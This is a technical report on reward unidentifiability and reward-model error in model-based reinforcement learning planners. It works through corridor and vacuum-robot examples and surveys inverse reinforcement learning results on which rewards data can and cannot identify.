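# Reward Unidentifiability and Reward-Model Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Planners

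## What reward models, world models and planners do

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with agents, which are programs that act in an environment step by step and adjust their behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to predict its environment and uses the predictions to choose its actions. Such an agent usually contains a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action; a reward model, which predicts how much reward a state or action brings; and a planner, which uses both models to search for behaviour with high predicted reward.

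The reward model is a weak point in this arrangement. Many different reward functions may fit its training data equally well, which is called reward unidentifiability. The learned function may also assign the wrong reward to some states, and the planner may steer toward those states.

### Markov decision processes

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the next state (or the probability of each possible next state) for each state and action, a reward function r that assigns a number to each state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

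For example, a robot vacuum cleaner is in the hall of a flat with two dirty rooms. The state records where the robot is and which rooms are still dirty. The robot can clean the living room or the kitchen, and each takes one time step. Under the transition rule, it ends up in the room it chose, and that room becomes clean. (A more realistic rule would leave it stuck on the edge of a rug one time in ten.) The reward is 5 for cleaning the living room, 2 for cleaning the kitchen and 0 for anything else.

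A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The return of a policy is the sum of the rewards it collects, with later rewards counting for less:

J = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, cleaning the living room first yields 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 6.8, and cleaning the kitchen first yields 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5. The optimal policy, the one with the highest return, is therefore to clean the living room first. Without discounting (γ = 1), both orders would yield 7 and be equally good. Where transitions involve chance, the agent's goal is to maximise the expected return, as Murphy (2024) states in *Reinforcement Learning*. Working systems discount much less steeply than this example. DreamerV3, an agent that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, uses γ = 0.997. At that rate, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 74 per cent of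 its weight, and one 1,000 steps away keeps about 5 per cent.

### One decision of an agent that plans

The vacuum cleaner in the example is given its state and the rules of the flat, but most agents have to learn these from observations such as camera images. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) describes one such agent, PlaNet, which uses small images to control simulated bodies, such as a walker that has to stand up and walk and a cup that has to catch a ball.

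To choose an action, PlaNet first uses an encoder, a network that compresses the images so far into an internal state. It then draws 1,000 random candidate sequences of 12 actions. For each sequence, the world model predicts the resulting internal states, which form an imagined rollout, and the reward model predicts a reward for each state. The planner adds up the predicted rewards, keeps the 100 sequences with the highest totals, and draws 1,000 new ones that resemble them. After ten rounds, the agent averages the last 100 sequences kept and carries out only the first action of that average. It plans again from scratch when the next image arrives.

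Multiplying these figures gives 120,000 predicted rewards for each choice of action, all for imagined states. PlaNet does not render these states as images, because the reward model takes the internal state as input. Skipping that step makes the search fast enough to use.

Hafner and colleagues also ran the same search with the true simulator in place of the learned models. On the reacher task, in which an arm earns reward only while its hand overlaps the goal, the mean score was 832 with the learned models and 964 with the simulator. On the cheetah running task the scores were 662 and 656, so using learned models did not lower the mean score there. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the shortfall on the reacher task came from the world model and how much from the reward model, because the simulator supplies both true transitions and true rewards.

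### Search at decision time and training in imagination

PlaNet has no policy network and chooses its action at each step by search. Murphy classifies this as decision-time planning and contrasts it with background planning, in which the agent uses its model ahead of time to improve a policy.

The best-known example of decision-time planning with a learned model is MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019). Its predecessor, AlphaZero, searched through future board positions using the built-in rules of the game. MuZero searches in much the same way but uses a learned model instead of the rules. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the two systems differ mainly in where the search model comes from. MuZero encodes the current position as a hidden state and builds a tree of possible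 futures from it. Each simulation follows promising actions down the tree until it reaches an untried action, where the model adds a new node with a predicted reward and a predicted value, which is an estimate of the return from that point on. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. Its hidden states only have to yield correct predictions of rewards, values and good moves, so they don't have to resemble real board positions.

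Longer search helps only as far as the model is accurate. In Go, a fully trained MuZero matched AlphaZero, which searches with a perfect model, even at 10 seconds of search per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. In Atari, the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this may be because the model is less accurate there.

Dreamer agents instead learn a policy from imagined rollouts. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first version, which repeatedly fits its world model and reward model to past experience, trains a policy network on imagined rollouts that start from remembered states, and acts in the environment to gather more experience. A second network learns to estimate the return beyond the end of each rollout, so that the policy accounts for later rewards. Across 20 control tasks, Dreamer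 averaged a score of 823, against 332 for PlaNet after the same amount of experience.

DreamerV3 keeps this design, with rollouts of 16 steps, and acts by sampling from the policy without lookahead. The reward model therefore affects its actions only through training, when the model's predictions, accurate or not, shape the policy's weights.

Dreamer 4 goes further and learns without interacting with the real environment at all. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on a fixed set of 2,541 hours of human play in the video game Minecraft. The goal was to obtain a diamond, which takes an experienced human about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The policy first learned to imitate the recorded players, then improved by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts, with a penalty that kept it close to a frozen copy of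 the imitating policy. It received no real rewards during the reinforcement learning, so which imagined behaviour was reinforced depended only on the agent's own reward model. When tested in the real game for 1,000 one-hour episodes, the agent crafted an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent of them and obtained a diamond in 0.7 per cent.

The two approaches overlap. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes how MuZero uses its search results both to choose moves and to train its policy network. By the end of training, the policy network alone plays Atari well. Both approaches are current, and a survey by Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, lists policy training in imagination and predict-then-act planning as separate applications of video world models. Both count as planning in the broad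 sense, since each looks for the behaviour that the learned models score highest.

### Where reward labels come from

A reward model learns from examples of behaviour paired with some indication of their reward. In games, the environment provides this indication. MuZero's reward model trains on the points an Atari game awards, or on the result of a board game, which counts as a reward of +1, 0 or −1 on the last move.

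Most tasks outside games have no built-in score. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) start from this problem in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, where they note that the objective for answering emails or running a business exists only in the user's intentions. They propose learning a reward function from the user's feedback and then training a policy on it, which separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. A person can give feedback by scoring behaviour, picking the better of two trajectories, or demonstrating the task. Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations to look for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is good.

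Demonstrations require someone who can do the task nearly as well as possible, while scores and comparisons require only someone who can judge the outcome. Leike and colleagues assume that judging is easier than doing for many tasks, but they grant exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may be as hard as finding it. Dreamer 4 is a mixed case because its dataset came with annotations of game events, which the researchers turned into yes-or-no rewards for 20 tasks.

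These sources provide different amounts of information. A score rates behaviour numerically, a comparison only ranks two trajectories, and a demonstration includes no numerical rating. Labels also tend to be scarce. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) notes that reward samples typically cost more than the samples used to train a world model, because they may require a human preference judgement or an expert's evaluation of a robot.

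### Why a planner needs a reward model

An agent that learns only from real experience does not need a reward model, because it receives a reward from the game or from a person after each action and only has to record it. A planning agent compares states that have not happened. Its world model predicts those states but not their rewards, so the agent needs a reward model to estimate them.

Abstract accounts of rational agents tend to pass over how an agent assigns value to a predicted future. AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that weighs every possible plan, comes with a function that returns the correct value of any future, in effect a utility oracle. Such a function exists for finished games of chess and Go, since a short program can check who won. But a search usually stops before the game ends, so the engine has to estimate the value of an unfinished position. For a task like keeping a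 flat tidy, a designer would have to write the oracle by hand, and it is hard to say what its input should be.

If the reward function reads the camera image, mess counts only while it is in view, and the robot can improve its score by turning to face a clean wall. The designer must also know in advance what every tidy flat looks like through that camera, and a new camera makes the function useless.

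The reward function could instead read the agent's internal state, which can hold information about the mess behind the robot. In PlaNet this state is 200 numbers from one part of the network and 30 from another, and training alone determines what they represent. Nobody can define "the ball is in the cup" in terms of these numbers before training, and further training may change their meaning.

The practical solution is to collect labelled examples and fit a reward function to them, using the world model's internal representation. The difficulty of writing a reward by hand does not prove that it is impossible. In some settings, designers can avoid the problem by having the world model translate its imagined states back into images or physical coordinates and running a hand-written reward program on those. Similarly, Hafner and colleagues note in introducing PlaNet that earlier work on planning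 with learned models typically assumed access to the true state and the reward function. A hand-written program is workable for a simulated cheetah rewarded for its speed, but it looks doubtful for judging whether a flat is tidy.

### Ambiguous data and wrong predictions

Reward unidentifiability is a property of data. Suppose an engineer watches the owner of the flat clean it by hand, always starting with the living room, and tries to infer how much the owner values a clean living room (L) and a clean kitchen (K). With γ = 0.9, starting with the living room is better whenever L + 0.9K > K + 0.9L, which simplifies to L > K. Rewards of 5 and 2 fit the observation, but so do 50 and 20, or 3 and 2.9. Watching the same routine on more mornings would not rule out any of these pairs.

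Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since rewards of 50 and 20 lead to the same decisions as 5 and 2 in any flat. Rewards of 3 and 2.9 also fit everything the engineer saw, but they can lead to different decisions when the layout changes. If a stack of boxes adds one step to every trip into the living room, going there first is still better under rewards of 5 and 2 (6.12 against 6.05), but going to the kitchen first is better under 3 and 2.9 (5.33 against 5.05).

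A particular fitted reward model has error when its output differs from the true reward at some state. Let ε be the largest such difference over all states and actions, and suppose the world model is perfect. Step t of a rollout then adds at most γᵗε of error to the predicted return, so the total error is at most ε/(1 − γ), or about 333ε at γ = 0.997. Timor and colleagues derive this term and a separate one for world-model error. The combined bound held in all 525 test configurations, but at the median it was about 65 times the actual gap, so it describes the worst case much better than the typical one. The researchers also show that when a policy trains on many rollouts, random noise in the rewards averages out, but systematic bias can remain however many rollouts it uses.

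The maximum ε covers every state and action, including those nobody labelled, so it includes errors that arise from unidentifiability. The data don't determine the reward at some states, but the trained model still assigns each of them a number, which depends on how the network extrapolates. An agent that keeps to familiar states may never encounter these errors. A planner, however, compares thousands of imagined states and keeps those with the highest scores, so it is partly searching for states whose reward the model overestimates.

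A reward model can also be wrong when the data are adequate in principle. The environment labels every step that DreamerV3 takes, yet a reward model of this type can still miss rare rewards. More labels of the same kind should eventually fix that error, but they would never distinguish 5 and 2 from 3 and 2.9. To tell those apart, the engineer has to watch the owner in a flat with boxes in the way, or ask what a clean kitchen is worth.

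## One behaviour, many rewards: a three-cell corridor

Many pairs of rewards fitted the flat owner's routine of starting with the living room. In a smaller example, we can list every reward that fits a behaviour. An agent moves along a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. It can go left, stay or go right, and it stays where it is if it walks into a wall. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent always goes right, whichever cell it is in. An observer who knows all this tries to work out which reward function the agent is maximising.

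### Three explanations of always going right

One candidate reward, "reach 3", gives +1 on each arrival in cell 3, and staying in the cell counts as arriving again. Another, "avoid 1", gives −1 on each arrival in cell 1. A third gives zero everywhere.

To check that always going right is optimal, we compute the return for each possible first action, assuming the agent goes right from then on. If no first action beats "right" in any cell, no policy beats always going right. Under "reach 3", an agent in cell 3 collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent in cell 2 also gets 10, because its first step ends in cell 3, and an agent in cell 1 gets 0.9 × 10 = 9. We compute the other entries the same way.

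| Cell | "Reach 3": left / stay / right | "Avoid 1": left / stay / right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 / 8.1 / 9 | −1 / −1 / 0 |
| 2 | 8.1 / 9 / 10 | −1 / 0 / 0 |
| 3 | 9 / 10 / 10 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

Going right is never worse than another action under either reward. But under "avoid 1", staying is just as good as going right in cell 2, and all three actions tie in cell 3. With zero reward, all actions tie in every cell, so every policy is optimal, including always going right.

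These ties can lead to high regret. Suppose the true reward is "reach 3" and an engineer gives a planner "avoid 1" instead. The planner may then stay in cell 2 forever, which is optimal under its own reward but earns nothing under the true one. Its regret from cell 2 is 10, the largest possible there. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) introduces reward unidentifiability with nearly the same example, in which an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A.

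### Ng and Russell's condition

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the complete set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. For rewards that depend only on the state, the condition is

(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(−1) R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

Here R lists the reward of each state, a1 is the observed action, P_a is the table of transition probabilities under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_a1)^(−1) R equals R + γP_a1 R + γ²P_a1² R + …, which is the return from each state if the agent takes a1 forever. Multiplying by P_a1 − P_a compares the returns from the states that the two actions lead to. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the observed action leads somewhere at least as valuable as any alternative does, if the agent takes the observed action from then on. The comparison omits the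 current step's reward because the agent collects it whichever action it takes.

In the corridor, let R₁, R₂ and R₃ be the rewards for being in each cell. (Paying on arrival instead only moves each payment one step earlier.) Always going right then gives these returns:

V₃ = 10R₃
V₂ = R₂ + 9R₃
V₁ = R₁ + 0.9R₂ + 8.1R₃

The condition requires V₁ ≤ V₂ ≤ V₃, which simplifies to two inequalities:

R₂ ≤ R₃ and R₁ ≤ 0.1R₂ + 0.9R₃.

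"Reach 3", (0, 0, 1), and "avoid 1", (−1, 0, 0), both satisfy the inequalities. So does (0.5, 0, 1), under which cell 1 has a higher reward than cell 2 and the agent crosses cell 2 only to reach cell 3. The set is large enough that if we drew the three rewards independently from a normal distribution centred on zero, always going right would be optimal for about 32 per cent of the draws.

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and saw it as a key issue for the method. Their remedy was a heuristic that picks the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from inferior ones. If we limit the corridor's rewards to the range from −1 to 1 and maximise the total gap between going right and the next-best action, the heuristic selects (−1, −1, 1). This is "reach 3" doubled and lowered by 1, so it leads to the same decisions. The heuristic gives one answer, but the observed behaviour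 supports that answer no better than it supports "avoid 1".

### Potential shaping

Like doubling every reward, potential shaping leaves the best decisions unchanged. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. With potentials of 0, 2 and 4 for cells 1, 2 and 3, the "reach 3" reward changes as follows.

| Move | "Reach 3" | After shaping |
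|---|---|---|
| 1→1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1→2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 2→1 | 0 | −2 |
| 2→2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 2→3 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 3→2 | 0 | −2.2 |
| 3→3 | 1 | 0.6 |

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that shaping never changes which policies are optimal. The optimal policies in the corridor therefore stay the same, even though walking towards cell 3 now brings more reward than being there and walking back incurs a penalty.

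The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Over the first T steps, shaping adds

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) cancels against −γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) cancels against −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. Only −Φ(s₀) and γᵀΦ(s_T) remain, and the second of these shrinks to zero as T grows. Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and the ranking of policies does not change. In the corridor, the optimal returns go from 9, 10 and 10 to 9, 8 and 6.

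This argument holds for any transition rule, so a shaped reward is as good as the original in any environment with the same states and discount factor. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case where every state has the same potential. If a task can end, the potential must be zero in the final states. Otherwise, the leftover term would add more reward to some endings than to others.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless one assumes more about the environment, any change to the reward other than potential shaping or multiplication by a positive number may make some suboptimal policy look optimal. They studied this because designers often add bonuses to a reward to speed up learning, and badly chosen bonuses had produced agents that behaved strangely. Suppose the corridor's designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step from cell 1 to cell 2, to encourage the agent to move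 right. Walking back and forth between cells 1 and 2 now returns 3/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 15.8, while going right and staying in cell 3 returns only 12. With potential shaping, the same round trip adds 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0, so the agent gains nothing by repeating it.

The proof assumes that the agent adds up rewards indefinitely, but many planners stop early. If a planner looks one step ahead without estimating the value of what comes after, the term γΦ(s₁) remains in its total. With potentials of 4, 2 and 0, this planner calculates −0.4 for staying in cell 1 and −2.2 for going right, so it never leaves. The leftover term shrinks as the search gets longer, but with a short horizon, two rewards from the same shaping family can produce different behaviour.

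### What a noisy demonstrator reveals

So far the agent has always taken the same action. Inverse reinforcement learning often assumes instead that the agent maximises its return plus a bonus of λ times the entropy of its choices, where entropy measures how unpredictable they are. The best policy then takes every action some of the time:

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

Q(s,a) is the return, including bonuses, after taking action a in state s, and V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) is the value of state s. A larger λ makes the choices more random.

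With λ = 1, the two candidate rewards produce noticeably different behaviour. The probabilities below come from solving these equations for the corridor, with rewards again given on arrival.

| Cell | "Reach 3": left / stay / right | "Avoid 1": left / stay / right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 / 0.20 / 0.61 | 0.15 / 0.15 / 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.06 / 0.17 / 0.77 | 0.08 / 0.38 / 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.10 / 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.37 / 0.37 |

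An agent rewarded for reaching cell 3 rarely stays in cell 2, while an agent rewarded only for avoiding cell 1 stays in cell 2 more than a third of the time. An agent with zero reward would choose each action with probability one third. An observer with enough data can distinguish the three rewards, because the frequency of a mistake shows how much reward the agent loses by making it.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what remains open. Given the action probabilities π, the rewards that could have produced them are those of the form

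r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where v is any function that assigns a number to each state, and E[v(s′)] is its average over the next state. The formula comes from rearranging the expression for π above. To see that any v will do, put this reward into the equation for the value and try v as the solution. The terms γE[v(s′)] cancel, and the right-hand side becomes v(s) + λ log Σₐ π(a|s). The probabilities add up to 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero, which leaves v(s), so v solves the equation. The equation has only one solution, so v is the agent's value function and π is its policy.

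Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. The corridor has nine rewards, one for each pair of cell and action. The policy supplies six independent probabilities, two per cell, because the three probabilities in each cell sum to one. That leaves three unknowns, the values v(1), v(2) and v(3), however long the observer watches.

Two rewards that fit the same noisy policy differ by a term of the form v(s) − γE[v(s′)], which is potential shaping with the sign of the potential reversed. An observer of the noisy agent can therefore distinguish "reach 3" from "avoid 1", but not from a shaped version of "reach 3". Setting v to zero gives the reward r = λ log π, under which the agent needs no foresight, since each action's immediate reward already accounts for its frequency. Cao and colleagues note that many algorithms tacitly assume such a short-sighted demonstrator. If the observer does not know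 λ, the scale of the reward is lost too, because doubling both λ and all the rewards yields the same probabilities.

Economists have studied the same model for decades under the name of dynamic discrete choice. In their version, the agent's choices only look random, because at each moment a random amount that the observer cannot see is added to the value of each option. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two versions predict identical data with suitable scaling, so an observer need not decide which is true.

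The economists' remedy is to assume the reward of one reference action, the anchor, in every state. In the corridor, let staying be the anchor and suppose that its reward is 0 in cells 1 and 2 and 1 in cell 3. For cell 2, Cao and colleagues' formula becomes 0 = log 0.174 + v(2) − 0.9v(2), so v(2) ≈ 17.5. The same calculation gives the other two values, and the three values together determine the remaining rewards. The answer depends on the rewards assumed for the anchor. If the observer wrongly assumes that staying has reward 0 in cell 3 as well, the formula returns a wrong reward that still fits every observed probability.

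### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, built a single framework that covers demonstrations, comparisons and several other data sources. They treat a data source as a function f that turns a reward function R into data, such as a policy or a ranking of trajectories. With unlimited data, a learner can at best narrow the possibilities down to the rewards R′ for which f(R′) = f(R). The learned reward's intended use is another function g, such as computing the optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if every reward consistent with the data gives the same result, meaning that f(R′) = f(R) always implies g(R′) = g(R).

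Their theorems give these answers for the corridor if every trajectory starts in cell 1. The shaped version is the one with potentials 0, 2 and 4. A fragment is any finite stretch of a trajectory, starting anywhere.

| Data source | Separates "reach 3" from "avoid 1"? | From its shaped version? | From its double? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One optimal policy, ties unknown | no | no | no |
| A policy that uses every optimal action | yes | no | no |
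| A noisy policy with known λ | yes | no | yes |
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | yes | no | yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | yes | no | yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | yes | yes | yes |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | yes | yes | no |

A policy that uses every optimal action is more informative than one that always picks a single optimal action, because it shows which actions are tied. Under "avoid 1", such an agent would sometimes wait in cell 2. Exact returns do not reveal the shaping here because it changes every return by −Φ(1), which is zero. If some trajectories started in cell 2, shaping would lower their returns by 2 and so be detectable.

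Comparisons of fragments are the most informative source in the table. In the model that Skalse and colleagues analyse, the probability that a person prefers one fragment to another depends on the difference in their returns. At the model's standard noise level, a person who holds the original reward prefers the single step from cell 2 to cell 3 over no step 73 per cent of the time. A person who holds the shaped reward prefers it 93 per cent of the time. Enough comparisons determine the reward of every possible move.

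People who make no errors reveal less than people who do, because their answers show only which fragment is better, not by how much. The size of the difference matters when outcomes involve chance. Suppose a task ends after one step, with outcomes worth 0, 1 and 3. Replacing the 1 with a 2 keeps the outcomes in the same order, but it makes the middle outcome better than an even gamble between the best and the worst, which is worth 1.5. The advantage of noisy answers is somewhat artificial, because it depends on the errors following the assumed formula exactly and on asking about each pair many times. Skalse and colleagues stress both conditions.

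Nearly all the data sources studied are sufficient for the most common use, which is computing an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from. The main exception is error-free comparisons. Combining two sources helps when each rules out reward functions that the other allows, but most of the sources leave similar ambiguities.

The ambiguity is a bigger problem if the learned reward has to work under a different transition rule. Suppose the floor of cell 2 is slippery, so that going right reaches cell 3 nine times in ten and otherwise leaves the agent in cell 2. Behaviour depends only on the action's average reward, which is 0.9 under "reach 3". A reward of 0 for arriving and 9 for slipping has the same average, so a noisy demonstrator would behave identically under both. Once the floor dries, going right gives a reward of 1 under the first and 0 under the second.

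Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward learned from such data can take any value and still fit the data. They have in mind robots trained in simulation and then used in the real world, but a planner has the same problem if its world model gets the probability of slipping wrong. The theorem applies to rewards that may depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, this particular freedom disappears, but the reward also can't be higher for arriving than for slipping.

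### When the demonstrator may be irrational

Every result so far assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function R paired with a decision procedure p, which maps rewards to policies and contains all the person's biases. (They call p a planner, which has a different meaning in this report.) The observer sees only the policy p(R) and has to recover both R and p.

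Without further assumptions, the observer learns nothing about the reward. For any reward and any policy, some decision procedure outputs that policy when given that reward. One such procedure ignores its input and always outputs the policy. In the corridor, even a reward of −1 on each arrival in cell 3 fits the observed behaviour if the agent seeks the lowest return.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and they find that the simplest pairs include absurd ones:

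- a reward of zero, with a procedure that always goes right regardless;
- a reward of 1 for going right and 0 for anything else, with a procedure that looks only at the immediate reward;
- a reward of −1 for going right, with a procedure that picks the lowest immediate reward.

This is because any pair that explains the behaviour also contains the policy, which we get by applying p to R. A few extra lines of code then turn the policy into any pair on the list, so none of these pairs can be much longer than the shortest explanation. Negating both the reward and the procedure also adds almost nothing to the program and yields the same behaviour, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite.

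Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to record how strongly each bias affects each decision, such as why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They support this conjecture with qualitative arguments. The result about opposite signs does not depend on it and is damaging enough by itself, because an assistant that adopted the opposite of "reach 3" would keep the agent out of cell 3. Armstrong and Mindermann add, using a bound from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, that whatever policy an assistant follows, some reward it cannot exclude gives that policy at least half the largest possible regret.

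Observing behaviour in more environments can reduce the other ambiguities, but it cannot distinguish an agent from one whose reward and procedure are both reversed, because the two act the same way everywhere. The observer can rule out the reversed reward by assuming only that the agent does better than someone who acts at random. If each arrival in cell 3 gives a reward of −1, always going right has the worst possible return, which contradicts the assumption. The assumption also rules out zero reward, under which every policy does equally well.

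The weaker assumption allows a larger set of rewards than assuming optimality would. For example, it allows rewards of 0, 1.2 and 1 for arriving in cells 1, 2 and 3. Under these rewards, always going right from cell 1 returns 10.2, which is more than the 6.5 from random behaviour but less than the 12 from the best policy, which moves to cell 2 and stays there.

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions, combined with data, will be enough. They point out that people routinely judge each other's wishes and lapses, and often agree, so people must share assumptions of this sort. But an assumption can be "modest", in that it requires little of the demonstrator, and still be false.

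In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how far an assumed decision procedure may depart from the real one. They expect every such model of human behaviour to be somewhat wrong, and derive the exact conditions under which the common models still lead to sound conclusions about the reward. The evidence they review from other groups is mixed. Chan and colleagues (2021) found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the decision procedure from data and ran into serious practical difficulties.

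### Feasible reward sets and structural priors

Recent work often keeps the whole feasible reward set, meaning every reward that fits the data, and looks for ways to shrink it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this with several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit on how much return it loses compared with the best policy. Each limit rules out some rewards, and the feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy all the limits.

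To apply this to the corridor, fix the scale by requiring the three cells' rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1. "Reach 3" is then (0, 0, 1), and "avoid 1" becomes (0, ½, ½). Suppose the agent that always goes right starts in cell 1 and loses at most 1. The two inequalities from Ng and Russell's condition loosen to

9R₂ ≤ 9R₃ + 1 and 10R₁ ≤ R₂ + 9R₃ + 1.

Both candidates still fit. We can separate them by adding a second agent that walks to cell 2, stops there, and loses at most 2. It would lose 9 under "reach 3", so that reward is no longer feasible, but it loses nothing under "avoid 1". Neither agent has to be optimal for this to work.

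Kim and colleagues prove that the set can only shrink as demonstrators are added, and that with enough variety among them it can approach the set an optimal demonstrator would give, even if none of them is close to optimal. The method depends on the declared limits. If the second agent really loses 9 but its declared limit is 2, the method discards the true reward. A constant reward also stays in the set however many demonstrators are added, because no policy loses anything under it, so Kim and colleagues need additional rules to choose a useful reward from the set.

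A structural prior, an assumption about the form of the reward, can also shrink the set. If the observer watches the noisy agent and assumes that its reward depends only on the cell it arrives in, shaping must add the same amount to 1→2, 2→2 and 3→2, which all end in cell 2. This is possible only if all three potentials are equal, so the noisy behaviour determines the reward up to a constant.

Shehab and colleagues study rewards that may change over time. This makes the ambiguity worse because each time step has its own free values. One of their priors is that the reward changes as rarely as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, extending each period for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour in it, then starting a new one. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes.

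A deadline makes the prior informative about the reward. On the last step, the agent's choices depend only on immediate reward. One step earlier, they also depend on the value of the next cell. If the reward is the same on both steps, comparing the two sets of action probabilities shows how much the agent values each cell. In the corridor, this determines the reward up to a constant.

A third prior treats the reward as a weighted sum of a few known features, such as "arrived in cell 1" and "arrived in cell 3", so that only the weights are unknown. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that, for rewards of this form, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The error measure counts a mistake in the weights only to the extent that it affects behaviour. If two features differ only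 by potential shaping, no number of demonstrations can show how to divide the weight between them, and the guarantee does not cover that division.

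## Choosing environments that tell rewards apart

A structural prior shrinks the feasible reward set by adding assumptions about the reward. An observer can also shrink the set by watching the same agent in a second environment, because two rewards that lead to the same behaviour in one environment may lead to different behaviour in another.

### A slippery corridor

In this version of the three-cell corridor, the floor of cell 2 is slippery, so going right from there takes the agent to cell 3 half the time and back to cell 1 the other half. Everything else stays the same, including γ = 0.9. The table gives the return of each first action in cell 2, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards.

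| First action in cell 2 | "Reach 3" | "Avoid 1" |
|---|---|---|
| left | 6.8 | −1 |
| stay | 7.6 | 0 |
| right | 8.4 | −0.5 |

Let V be the best return from cell 2 under "reach 3". If the agent goes right without slipping, it collects 10. If it slips, it needs one more step to walk back, so it returns to cell 2 after two steps, which is worth 0.81V. This gives V = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.81V, or about 8.4. Waiting a step first returns 0.9V, about 7.6, so the agent goes right immediately. An agent that only avoids cell 1 gains nothing by reaching cell 3 and risks a loss of 1, so it stays in cell 2.

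In the first corridor, going right was consistent with both rewards. In the slippery one, an observer can rule out "avoid 1" if the agent goes right from cell 2, or "reach 3" if it stays there.

Many other rewards are still consistent with the observation. Set the reward of cell 1 to 0 and that of cell 3 to 1, and let x, between 0 and 1, be the reward of cell 2. "Reach 3" then has x = 0, and "avoid 1" is equivalent to x = 1. Staying in cell 2 returns 10x. Trying once to go right, and settling in cell 2 after a slip, returns 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9x. These returns are equal at x = 10/11, so an agent that goes right has shown only that x is no more than about 0.91. The test is weak because a slip only loses the agent time. If the agent slips nine times in ten, the threshold falls to 0.53, and if it slips 99 times in a hundred, the threshold falls to 0.09.

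Some changes to the corridor give no new information about the rewards of an agent that always goes right. Suppose the floor of cell 2 is dry again, but going left from cell 3 sends the agent back to cell 1. Always going right is optimal for exactly the same rewards as in the original corridor, because the change only worsens an action the agent already had no reason to take.

### What no environment can reveal

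*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows how much an observer can learn about an agent's reward by freely choosing the agent's environments. It assumes that the agent receives a reward for arriving in each state and behaves optimally in every environment. Two rewards then produce the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment exactly when one equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Amin and Singh call the ambiguity between such rewards representational and regard it as harmless, like the choice between dollars and cents. They call the remaining ambiguity experimental because experiments can remove it.

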